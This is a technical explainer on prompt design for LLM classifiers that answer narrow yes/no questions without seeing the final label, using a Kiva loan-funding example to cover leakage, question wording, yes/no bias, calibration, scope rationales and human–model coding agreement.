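# Prompt design for LLM classifiers that answer yes/no questions without seeing the final label

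## What is a question-based classifier, and which label is hidden from the model?

A text classifier assigns each text a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". In a question-based classifier, a large language model (LLM), called the *answering model*, answers several narrow yes/no questions about the text instead of being asked for the label directly. A separate *combiner*, which can be a vote, a regression or a short program, then uses the answers to predict the label, called the *target*. In the strict form of the design, the answering model's prompt does not mention the target.

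Researchers use this design, or close variants of it, in several kinds of work. Rubric grading means judging a document against a list of criteria. In *ROBoto2* (2025), a model helps reviewers answer the "signalling questions" used to assess a clinical trial's risk of bias, and experts can change any of its answers. In policy enforcement, *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) breaks an organisation's written policy into narrow questions and uses ordinary Python code to combine the answers into a verdict. Social scientists use models to code text, which means sorting it into categories. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by covert AI agents, a model coded each comment separately against fixed definitions. Researchers also use the design to predict later outcomes. *Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) predicts which startup founders will build very large companies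 and which small loans will fail to attract funding.

### From questions to a prediction

The running example is the loan task, where the target is whether a loan on Kiva expires unfunded. Kiva is an online platform where many lenders jointly fund small loans, and requests include a narrative about the borrower. A request expires if it has not reached its goal when its fundraising window closes, which happened to 4.4% of the 5,000 loans that Griffin and colleagues sampled.

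A domain expert or another language model first writes the questions, q_1 to q_k. For their founder task, Griffin and colleagues showed a model 20 profiles at a time, half of them from successful founders where possible, and asked for ten questions each time. After 25 rounds, they had 240 usable questions. Muric, Delay and Minton (2024), in *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, gave a model no examples, only the question they ultimately wanted to answer, and asked for four others that would help answer it.

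The answering model then takes text number i together with question number j and returns an answer:

`a_ij = LLM(x_i, q_j)`

YES becomes 1 and NO becomes 0. Some designs add an abstention option, such as "unknown", for texts that give no evidence either way. Muric and colleagues code it as 0.5. Griffin and colleagues allow only YES or NO, and count any unreadable reply as NO. The formula assumes one question per prompt. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) puts all ten of its questions into a single prompt, so each answer can also depend on the other questions.

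The answers fill a table with one row per text and one column per question. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, treat each row as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands in for the text. The combiner g works from the row alone and never reads the text:

`y_i = g(a_i1, ..., a_ik)`

Here y_i is the predicted target for text i. The simplest g is a vote, which predicts a positive case when at least T of the k answers are YES. A logistic regression multiplies each answer by a weight fitted on labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A program can also apply exceptions, or send the model a second question only after a certain answer to the first.

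This example shows the arithmetic with three invented loans and three invented questions. Suppose that if at least two of the answers about a loan are NO, the combiner predicts that the loan will expire.

| Loan | Says what the money will buy? | Says how the borrower earns a living? | Mentions an earlier loan repaid? | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | funded |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | expires |
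| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | expires |

A YES to any of these questions is presumably evidence for funding, so this vote counts the NOs. A regression would account for the direction automatically by fitting negative weights.

### One complete prompt

The following prompt would fill the first column of that table. It is an invented example.

> Read the narrative and answer the question.
>
> **Question:** Does the narrative say what the money will buy?
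>
> **Scope:** A named good or service counts as YES. A general aim counts as NO because it doesn't say what the borrower will buy.
>
> **Examples:**
> "to buy two sewing machines": YES
> "to expand her tailoring shop": NO
>
> **Narrative:** [text of the narrative]
>
> Answer with one word, YES or NO.

The scope note defines the boundary between YES and NO. The two worked cases are few-shot examples. "To expand her tailoring shop" is a *near miss*, a negative case that resembles a positive one (same trade, same kind of borrower, same hopeful tone) but falls outside the question's scope. The last line specifies the permitted answers. Software can enforce it by blocking every other output, which is called constrained decoding.

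A narrative that asks for "$400 for a second-hand freezer" gets a YES under this prompt, and one that asks for "$400 to help her shop grow" gets a NO. "To buy stock for her shop" is harder to classify because stock is a kind of good but hardly a named one, and the current scope note does not settle the case.

### What each part of the system knows

The prompt contains nothing about lenders, funding or expiry, but whoever wrote the question very likely had all of these in mind, and the combiner cannot be fitted without them. The prompts that Butler and colleagues print show this division. Their question-writing prompt contains a description of the task, the possible labels and a sample of labelled texts. After the first round, it also includes the classifier's errors and, for each question, the share of texts in each class that got a yes. Their answering prompt contains only the questions,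 the text and an instruction on format. The logistic regression receives the table of zeros and ones and, during training, the true labels.

Butler and colleagues use one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both to write the questions and to answer them. The prompt for writing questions can include the target as long as the prompt for answering them does not, so hiding the target does not require a model that knows nothing about the task.

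Some question-based classifiers don't hide the target from the model. Muric and colleagues ask the answering model their main question along with the four supporting ones. In their example, the main question is whether a patient speaks English according to the medical records, and one supporting question is whether the records mention an interpreter. The combiner receives the model's answer to the main question as one more column.

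Two facts about the target could reach the answering model. The first is the outcome of the particular loan, which normally takes no effort to leave out because a narrative posted before fundraising begins does not contain it. The second is that the answers will be used to predict funding. Hiding this takes care, because a single stray phrase in the scope note or the examples can reveal it.

### Why hide the target?

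A model that has the target in its prompt can form an overall guess about the loan and then answer each question to fit that guess. For example, it might answer NO to the purchase question because the narrative looks weak, regardless of what the narrative says about freezers. The loan's row in the table then holds one guess repeated k times instead of k separate observations, and anyone who reads the row to find out why the system flagged the loan gets a wrong explanation. The general problem is called leakage in work on concept bottlenecks, which are models that route a prediction through human-readable concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as the concept layer passing on information about the target that the concept labels do not contain.

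Medical researchers have long had a similar rule for human assessors. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), a guide to reporting clinical prediction models, says that researchers building a diagnostic model should measure the predictors without knowing the patient's outcome, because knowing it could artificially inflate the association between the two. It adds that assessors may also need to be blind to the other predictors when a predictor requires subjective interpretation. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) includes the same point among the 34 narrow questions that reviewers answer before rating a prediction model overall. Studies do not always follow or report this practice. According to *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer*, raters in two of the reviewed studies already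 knew the pathology result when they annotated images, and twelve studies did not specify whether their raters knew it.

These rules mostly concern the individual outcome. *Deviating from IDSA treatment guidelines for non-purulent skin infections*, a study of emergency-department records, is a closer precedent for hiding the purpose. The investigators kept the data extractors unaware of the study's objectives and hypotheses, and had one person record the first visit and another record the follow-up visits, which contained the outcomes.

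In treatment trials, blinding human assessors makes more difference when the assessment needs more judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares odds ratios from trials with and without blinded assessors. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means that the unblinded trials exaggerated the treatment's benefit. The ratio was 1.01 for objective and subjective outcomes pooled, but 0.64 for subjective yes/no outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). *The impact of blinding on trial results* draws on three within-trial comparisons and concludes, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessment probably leads to overestimated benefits. If answering models behave at all similarly, hiding the target should matter more for "Is the borrower's plan realistic?" than for "Does the narrative name a price?"

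That is still an argument by analogy. Evidence from language models points the same way, but it is also indirect. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that adding one sentence about the consequences of a verdict shifted LLM judges' verdicts on identical texts by up to 9.8 percentage points.

Hiding the target also has a drawback. A human coder who knows what a study is for can use that knowledge to interpret a vague question, but the answering model can't. Mazza and Levi's answering model receives a question and its input without the surrounding policy, so each question must include its own definitions, scope and exceptions.

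### Three things called a "rationale"

That requirement introduces the term "rationale," which causes a lot of confusion because it can refer to three different pieces of text in or around such a prompt.

A *scope rationale* is the designer's note on what counts as yes, what doesn't, and why. In the loan prompt, it is the passage on named goods and general aims. A *purpose statement* explains why the answer matters for the target. For the loan question, it might read, "Lenders pass over vague requests, which then expire unfunded." This sentence doesn't help the model decide about sewing machines, and it reveals the target. A *reasoning trace* is text that the model writes before its answer, such as "The narrative names a freezer, which is a good, so the answer is YES." The designer writes the scope rationale and purpose statement in advance and uses the same ones for every loan, whereas the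 model writes a new trace each time.

A scope rationale can become a purpose statement. For example, "A general aim does not count, because lenders distrust it" sets the right boundary but also reveals its purpose. The prompt above instead gives a reason that concerns only the purchase. Published usage doesn't help distinguish the two, since Mazza and Levi use "rationale" both for a strong model's explanation of a training label and for an explanation added to a verdict afterward.

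### Measuring the answers and the predictions

A question-based classifier's answers should match those of careful human readers, and its predictions should match the true target. Butler and colleagues recommend validating the two separately, because a model that misreads the texts can make the combiner's predictions wrong even when the combiner's logic is transparent.

For the predictions, plain accuracy (the share of correct labels) misleads when the target is rare. Take 1,000 loans of which 44 expire, the rate in the Kiva sample. A classifier that always predicts "funded" is 95.6% accurate and useless. Now suppose that a combiner flags 50 loans and 20 of these do expire. Its accuracy is lower, at 94.6%, yet it has found something. Three other measures register this:

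- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 20/50 = 0.40.
- *Recall* is the share of true positives that the classifier flags, here 20/44 = 0.45.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, `2PR / (P + R)`, here 0.43. It is high only when both are high.

Griffin and colleagues report a variant, F0.5, that gives precision more weight because investors lose time on every wrongly shortlisted founder. Computing the measures for each class can also reveal a bias that overall accuracy hides. When Butler and colleagues asked a model directly whether credit applicants were at risk of default, it called most of them risky. Its recall was at least 0.80 for the risky class and at most 0.26 for the other. Accuracy on the balanced test set was 50.7%, which alone could be mistaken for a sign that the task was hard.

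For the answers, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two readers for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

`κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If a model and a human each answer YES to 80% of narratives, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. In *How Far Did They Go?*, the coding model agreed with one human rater on 94.7% of cognitive-bias labels, for a kappa of 0.895. The researchers had used the same evaluation set to revise their definitions, so the accuracy is an upper bound. Kappa can also be used to filter labels. *BiasTrace* (2026), which used a model to label the reasoning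 traces of other models, checked the labelling model against 100 human-labelled traces and dropped two labels whose kappa fell below 0.3.

A high kappa does not show where the remaining errors fall. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even a model with 95% accuracy can bias later estimates by an arbitrary amount if its errors are systematically related to the variables under study. An answering model makes errors of this kind if it guesses the target and resolves its few doubtful answers to match that guess.

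## How does the wording of a question change the answer?

Many doubtful answers come from the question rather than the narrative. If a careful reader could defend either YES or NO, something else must determine the answer, such as the model's general tendency to output "no" or incidental phrasing.

### Writing a question that the text can answer

The loan prompt asks whether the narrative says what the money will buy. Here is a worse version of that question:

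> Does the borrower have a fairly detailed plan for the money and the experience to carry it out?

A question that asks whether the borrower has both a detailed plan for the money and relevant experience combines two claims. A narrative that lists two sewing machines to buy but never mentions earlier work gets a NO, and so does one that describes twenty years of tailoring but no plan. The table then records the same zero for two very different borrowers. Splitting the question allows the classifier to ask about the plan alone, as in "Does the borrower have a fairly detailed plan for the money?"

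When a question is about the borrower, the model can use only the narrative to answer it. If the borrower has a careful plan but left it out of the narrative, the model has to guess at it from the tone. The question "Does the narrative give a fairly detailed plan for the money?" is about something the model can observe.

The remaining fault is "fairly detailed", which sets no standard for how much detail is enough. It could mean detailed for a Kiva narrative or detailed for a bank's business plan. "Does the narrative say what the money will buy?" asks instead about something a reader can point to. "Strong", "unusual" and "enough" cause the same trouble. The new question is narrower, though. A narrative can name a freezer and still describe a hopeless business, so other questions have to cover what this one leaves out.

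A designer can partly automate these checks. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to break factual claims into questions, includes a five-item checklist for each candidate. It tests whether the candidate is a question, asks about one thing, avoids joining distinct points with "and" or "or", can be verified, and refers to a specific detail of the claim. The last test doesn't apply to the loan task, because the same question has to fit every narrative.

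How a question is split should also depend on what the answers are meant to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared ways for a model to judge an answer against a reference text. Where the label depended on completeness, splitting the answer into claims did worse than one overall judgement, presumably because every claim in an answer can be correct while something is missing. Splitting the reference instead, and checking whether the answer covered each piece, beat the overall judgement by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points on one dataset. To check whether a narrative covers the item, its price and the supplier, a designer should therefore write one question for each.

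### Can a model tell which questions are clear?

Asking a model which draft questions need no judgement would be convenient, and Rhodes (2026) tested roughly this in *Not Self-Decidable*. The study's unit is the predicate, a single condition that a rule imposes. A predicate is "decidable" if a fixed procedure can return the exact answer from explicitly stated facts, without interpretation, weighing of degree or value judgement. For example, "logs are retained for twenty-four months" is decidable, but "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgement.

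Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) each labelled 832 predicates from six collections as decidable or judgement. Some collections were easy by design. The harder ones came from the EU AI Act, guidance by the US financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a deployed credit agent. Including variations in the instructions and wording, there were about 22,000 labels.

On the easy collections, agreement between pairs of models was nearly perfect, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On the 231 predicates from regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these predicates decidable, and Llama labeled 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. The models seem to have ranked the predicates similarly but used different thresholds for decidability. No model was consistently the strictest, though. On the credit agent's 73 rules, GPT-4o labeled 62 decidable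 and Llama 48.

Rewording the question also changed the models' answers. When Rhodes wrapped predicates in neutral phrasing that kept their meaning, Opus changed its label on 33% of borderline predicates and 5% of clear ones. GPT-4o changed its label on 44% and 7%. Sonnet and Llama showed no such gap in this test, although Sonnet did when another model wrote the paraphrases.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but the new agreement was often wrong. A longer rubric with worked examples cut the share of EU AI Act predicates on which the models disagreed from 65% to 34%. Across the regulatory text, the labels that became unanimous with the longer rubric were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for predicates on which the models had agreed without it.

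"Right" here means matching another language model's labels, which is a weak standard. The disagreement doesn't depend on those labels, and it reappeared on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted (kappa 0.34 to 0.48). The models are also old. The one reasoning model that Rhodes added was small and called more of the regulatory predicates decidable than any other model did.

The study measured how models sort conditions, not how well they answer them, so its lesson for question writing is indirect. One model's judgement that a question is clear is weak evidence that it is. Unanimous agreement among several models is better evidence, but still imperfect. On regulatory text, it was 97% precise but recovered only a fifth of the decidable predicates. On the agent's rules, it was 83% precise because the models made the same mistakes as one another. Those rules often look mechanical because they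 mention fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. "Does the narrative state a specific purpose?" similarly looks factual, but deciding what counts as "specific" requires judgement.

Code can often answer a truly decidable question, such as whether the requested amount exceeds $500, without a language model. The answering model is most useful for questions that require reading but little judgment. If a designer keeps a question of degree, a scope rationale has to supply the standard that the question lacks.

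### Do models lean towards yes or no?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and a common estimate of its size is around 10%. Since language models learn from human text, they might do the same.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on 37,975 question variations drawn from nine tasks on legal texts. Seven tasks were in English, one was in German and one was in Polish. Each question came in five forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". The other four were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that...?", "Don't you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?"

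In English, the plain yes/no form made every model more likely to answer "no". GPT-4o chose the second option in 37% of neutral questions but answered "no" to 63% of the equivalent yes/no questions. In German and Polish, the effect had no consistent direction. A shift towards "no" improved accuracy where a model had been answering "yes" too often and reduced it elsewhere.

The "disagree" results fit poorly with Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. GPT-4o had chosen the first option 2,129 times, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" equally often. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency would require. In all the English results, the models endorsed the first option less often when the question became yes/no, a change that also removed that option's advantage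 of being listed first.

Later work shows that the direction depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words like "probably" and "might", mostly with extended reasoning switched off. It defined bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is no.

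| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.94 | 0.10 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95 | 0.22 | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.64 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.34 |

Overall accuracy can hide such a tilt (Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8%), so Hasan and colleagues recommend reporting the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the level of a coin flip. The same check works for any question in a classifier if a person has answered that question for some of the narratives.

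Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found a more uniform pattern when eight recent models judged short moral stories in six languages. Every combination of model and language leaned towards "no" on plain questions. On average, the share of replies that judged an act wrong was 22 percentage points lower when the question was "Was it wrong?" than when it was "Was it right?" Overall, "no" is the better guess for which way a current large model leans, but a designer should measure the lean for the model and question they are using.

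This bias also depends on how clear the case is. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas and found that opposite wordings produced consistent answers when a model strongly favored one side, but not when it was close to undecided. If this holds for factual questions, most of the bias will occur in unclear narratives such as "to buy stock for her shop", and a more precise question will reduce it.

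### Yes/no answers compared with ratings

Part of the tilt toward "no" comes from forcing a binary choice. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 value statements, using either a yes/no answer or a scale from 0 to 10. The models supported the statements 60.7% of the time with yes/no answers and 74.5% of the time on the scale, where a rating above the midpoint counted as support.

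A second experiment, with 213 news headlines, tested whether the models were biased towards negative judgements, the word "no", or both. The models judged 24.6% of headlines positive when the answers were labelled K and L instead of yes and no, compared with 39.9% when they used a rating scale. The share rose to 59.3% when "no" was the label for a positive headline. The models thus had a bias towards negative judgements and a separate bias towards the word "no". Their ratings showed no systematic bias relative to human ratings, but their binary answers were too negative.

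The result suggests that a binary question can behave like a rating with a cutoff above the midpoint, although it comes from 2024 models playing respondents rather than reading loan narratives. For a question of degree, a designer could ask for a rating and use labelled examples to set the cutoff.

### Negative and leading questions

Negative questions can be ambiguous. A "yes" to "Doesn't the narrative say what the money will buy?" can mean that it does or that it doesn't. Huang and colleagues compared the first word of each reply with the full sentence that followed. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A classifier that uses only the first word would record many of those answers backwards.

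The placement of the negation also matters. Hasan and colleagues found that models averaged 52.3% accuracy on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 61 points lower with the "not" wording. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested leading tags on 106 models and found that their effects also varied widely from one model to the next. It is safer to ask a plain positive question without "not", "don't you agree" or "right?"

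### Asking in both polarities

The effect of wording that tilts answers toward YES or NO depends partly on how the answers are combined into a label. A regression can correct for some of a constant tilt, but a vote with a fixed threshold can't. If the tilt turns the answers for two narratives into NO, neither method can use that question to tell them apart.

One remedy is to ask the question in both polarities, so that YES to one version means the same as NO to the other. For the loan question, the reverse is "Does the narrative leave out what the money will buy?" Let p₁ be the share of replies to the original question that say the purchase is stated, and p₂ the share of replies to the reversed question that imply the same. Huang and colleagues use the half-sum as the judgement and the half-difference as the bias:

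`judgement = (p₁ + p₂) / 2`

`bias = (p₁ − p₂) / 2`

Suppose the model reads "to buy stock for her shop" ten times under each wording. It answers YES to the original question four times, so p₁ = 0.4. It answers NO to the reversed question eight times, so p₂ = 0.8. The judgement is 0.6, which counts as a YES, whereas the original question alone would have given a NO. The bias is −0.2, a tilt towards "no".

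With only one reply per wording, the same bias toward NO appears as a NO to both questions. The designer can record that contradiction as 0.5 or have a person review the narrative.

The method works only if the two questions are true opposites. "Is the plan realistic?" and "Is the plan unrealistic?" are not, because a plan can be neither. A measured bias near zero is also weaker evidence that the model is unbiased than it looks. In Huang's study, GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning had a contrast of only −0.08 between opposite wordings, on a scale from −1 to 1. When neutral labels replaced yes and no, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

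Asking twice doubles the cost. It is cheaper to ask both versions of each question on a few hundred narratives and rewrite any question with a large bias.

### Correcting for the model's prior

The other remedy keeps the question as it is and adjusts the model's probabilities to correct for its prior, which is its leaning towards one answer regardless of the text. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating the prior by replacing the text with a content-free input such as "N/A". The model's probabilities for each real text are then divided by the probabilities it gives for that input. Later methods estimate the prior from real items.

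*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages the log-probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and to "no" over about 100 items, half with each correct answer, and subtracts those averages from the log-probabilities for every new item. An unbiased model would give both words the same average on balanced items, so any gap between the averages is the model's prior preference for one word.

Suppose the averages for the loan question are −1.2 for YES and −0.4 for NO, and a new narrative gets −0.9 for YES and −0.6 for NO. The uncorrected answer is NO, because −0.6 is higher. The correction reverses it:

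`YES: −0.9 − (−1.2) = +0.3`

`NO: −0.6 − (−0.4) = −0.2`

The narrative made YES more likely than it usually is for this question and NO less likely, so the corrected answer is YES.

The gains were largest for weak models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% on one set of reading-comprehension questions. The correction added 28.9 points, and the 2021 method added 11.8. The version trained to follow instructions started at 86.6%, and the correction added 2.1 points.

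Corrections rarely transferred. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement in both bias and accuracy. About 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format met that standard, as did 22% of transfers to another dataset. A classifier with 30 questions would probably need 30 separate corrections, each with its own hand-answered narratives. The classifier would also need access to the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

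A related method, batch calibration, avoids the hand-labelling by averaging the model's outputs over unlabelled items. This is risky when most items have the same correct answer. If 90% of narratives include what the money will buy, the average reflects that true rate as well as the model's prior, and subtracting it would push correct YES answers towards NO.

### Asking several rewordings and voting

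Even rewordings with the same meaning and polarity can produce different answers. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting questions into six types. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt. With the best prompt, the model had to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected. With the worst, it had to say what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect.

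*FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on law, medicine, finance and simulated robot instructions, and found that models can have moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency across phrasings. A good score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well a reworded prompt will perform.

Liu's remedy was to take a majority vote over ten prompts, which cut the spread of results by about 90% and raised average accuracy by about 9% compared with single prompts. Liu tested this on a six-way task with small, older models, so the gain may well be smaller for a clear yes/no question on a current model.

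Voting helps less when the rewordings change what the question means. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had a model write three interpretations of each yes/no question and took a majority vote over the answers. Compared with asking the original question, the vote raised GPT-4's accuracy on biomedical questions from 68.5% to 81.8%, but lowered it on two general-knowledge sets, from 80.4% to 77.9% and from 74.9% to 69.7%. An interpretation can resolve an ambiguity wrongly, and the vote then includes an answer to a different question.

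Voting across wordings also can't remove an error that all the wordings share. If a model is biased towards "no", its answers to ten positive phrasings will mostly be skewed the same way, so a sensible set would include reversed versions.

Asking 30 questions about 5,000 narratives takes 150,000 calls with one wording per question and 1.5 million with ten. Instead of using all ten on every narrative, a designer can try them on a labelled sample and rewrite any question whose answers keep changing. They can also pick the wording that scores best on that sample, as long as they measure its reported accuracy on different narratives.

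## What does a scope rationale add to a question?

A scope rationale records what the designer decided about an unclear case and why, so that the model can treat similar narratives the same way. For example, if a narrative says "To buy stock for her shop", the answer to "Does the narrative say what the money will buy?" is unclear until the designer decides whether stock counts. Voting over ten wordings of the question can't settle this, because the case is unclear under all of them.

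### The parts of a scope rationale

The loan prompt had a two-sentence note. A fuller version has five parts:

| Part | What it does | Text for the loan question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Fixes the meaning of YES | YES means that the narrative names at least one good or service that the loan will pay for. |
| Inclusions | Covers cases that a strict reader might reject | The kind of item is enough, without a brand, quantity or price. Services such as schooling or a roof repair count. |
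| Exclusions | Covers cases that a generous reader might accept | A general aim, such as growing the business, counts as NO. So does an item that the borrower already owns or sells. |
| Borderline cases | Decides cases on which careful readers would split | "Stock" or "supplies" alone counts as NO. "Rice and cooking oil to sell" counts as YES. |
| Reason for the line | Guides the model on cases that the note does not list | A reader should be able to tell what would appear on the receipt. |

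The reason helps with cases the note does not list. Suppose a narrative asks for money "to pay her suppliers". The note does not mention suppliers, but the answer is NO because a reader could not tell what the receipt would show. "To pay a carpenter for new shelves" gets a YES because a reader could tell. This reason also concerns only the purchase, so it does not reveal the target.

A designer could count "stock" as YES instead of NO, and the answers would be just as consistent. The right choice depends on what the designer wants the column to measure.

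### From codebooks to prompts

Social scientists who employ people to code texts give them a codebook, which describes each category and how to apply it. *Introducing HALC* (Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf, 2025) presents a procedure for turning codebooks into prompts and lists four components of a category description for human coders: definitions, instructions, examples and codes. In the loan prompt, the scope rationale contains the definition and instructions, the few-shot examples serve as the examples, and the last line gives the codes, YES and NO.

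*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reprints a codebook that Halterman and Keith adapted for language models. The codebook sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Most categories have a definition, a "clarification" that extends it, a "negative clarification" that limits it, and examples with reasons. Assassination, for instance, covers failed attempts but not drone strikes, which have their own category. In one example, an attack by unknown assailants on a woman and her son counts as terrorism rather than assassination because nothing suggests that the attackers targeted those two people in particular.

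A codebook written for people may need changes before a model can use it. Human coders who have read the whole codebook keep the other categories in mind, as Reich and colleagues point out, but a model that receives one category has no information about the rest. In the loan classifier, another question asks how the borrower earns a living. The purchase question therefore needs its own line about items the borrower already sells, or "she sells vegetables" might get a YES.

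Reich and colleagues also advise against negations and recommend describing what the model should code. They base this on earlier literature, but it fits the finding by Hasan and colleagues that models did much worse on questions with "not correct" than with "incorrect". A scope rationale still needs exclusions, but it can state them without negated instructions, for example with "A general aim counts as NO" instead of "Do not count general aims".

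### When people and models share a codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested how far a shared codebook gets readers to agree. They took one yes/no concept, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, from each of 14 published political-science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, dating from May 2024 (Mistral 7B) to April 2026 (GPT-5.5), coded every text. The three authors, all PhD students trained in political science, coded the same texts without discussing hard cases. In addition, 165 crowd workers coded 20 texts each.

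Every codebook followed a template with seven parts:

1. a role for the coder
2. the topic
3. a description of the original study and its data
4. a definition of the category
5. classification rules, with one line each for YES, NO and tricky cases
6. a list of related keywords
7. an instruction to reason step by step

Most of the original studies had no published codebook, so GPT-5.5 drafted the study-specific parts from each article and the authors corrected them. The definition and each rule could be at most ten words long.

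The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle more than two coders:

`α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)`

Alpha among the three humans ranged from 0.87 for attacks on an opponent to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where they agreed no more often than chance. Splitting the tasks at an alpha of 0.4 gives two groups of seven:

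| | Tasks with higher human agreement | Tasks with lower human agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha between humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the humans, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' match with one human when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one human when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and they had trouble with the same texts. Experts had trouble with them too, so expertise evidently did not resolve what the codebook left unclear. For two of the studies, the researchers had experts with doctorates in political science code 20 texts. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided.

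Crowd workers agreed less with the three authors than models did. On the 20-text samples, half of which the researchers chose because models disagreed about them, average alpha with the authors was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders to capable models. But their human benchmark is lenient, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more than their three coders, who had no training or practice round. Matching people at an alpha of 0.28 also means little, because readers who agree so little can't reliably fill a column of a classifier's table. When a question produces such low agreement, the designer should rewrite it before looking for a better model.

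Alpha can also be low because one answer is rare. In each of four studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts. With 100 texts and so few positives, a single changed label can change alpha substantially. A designer should check the raw agreement before discarding a question about something few narratives mention.

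### Which parts of the note raise agreement?

One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether a Cold War memo to a US leader mainly concerned an adversary's politics or its military. The codebook's only guidance on tricky cases was that mixed texts "may be hard to code." After the researchers revised the codebook, alpha among the three humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. Two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer, revised codebook.

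The paper attributes the gain to clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the two versions printed in its appendix have the same definition and rules. The revised one adds four worked examples from the original study, two political and two military. If the coders used those versions, the examples made the difference, although the three humans may also have improved because they were reading the same 100 texts a second time.

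The comparison between crowd workers avoids that last problem because the researchers randomly assigned different people to each version of the codebook. Workers with the revised version disagreed less with each other, but their agreement with the three authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

A separate analysis looked at the parts of the template individually. The researchers switched six components on and off in every combination, which gave 64 prompts per study, and ran them on seven open-weight models. They then estimated how much each component changed the models' average agreement with the three humans:

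| Component | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Classification rules | +3.1 |
| Related keywords | +1.6 |
| Role | +1.3 |
| Definition | +0.6 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | +0.6 |
| Description of the study and data | +0.3 |

The rules for YES, NO and tricky cases helped most. The definition probably added little because, at ten words, it often only restated the topic. All the effects are small, but they are averages over many texts that any version of the prompt would get right. For six of the seven models, switching components changed the answers more often on texts the humans had disagreed on. None of the seven models is from 2026, so the ranking may differ for current ones. The template also has no slot for the reason behind a line, so that part of a scope rationale was not tested.

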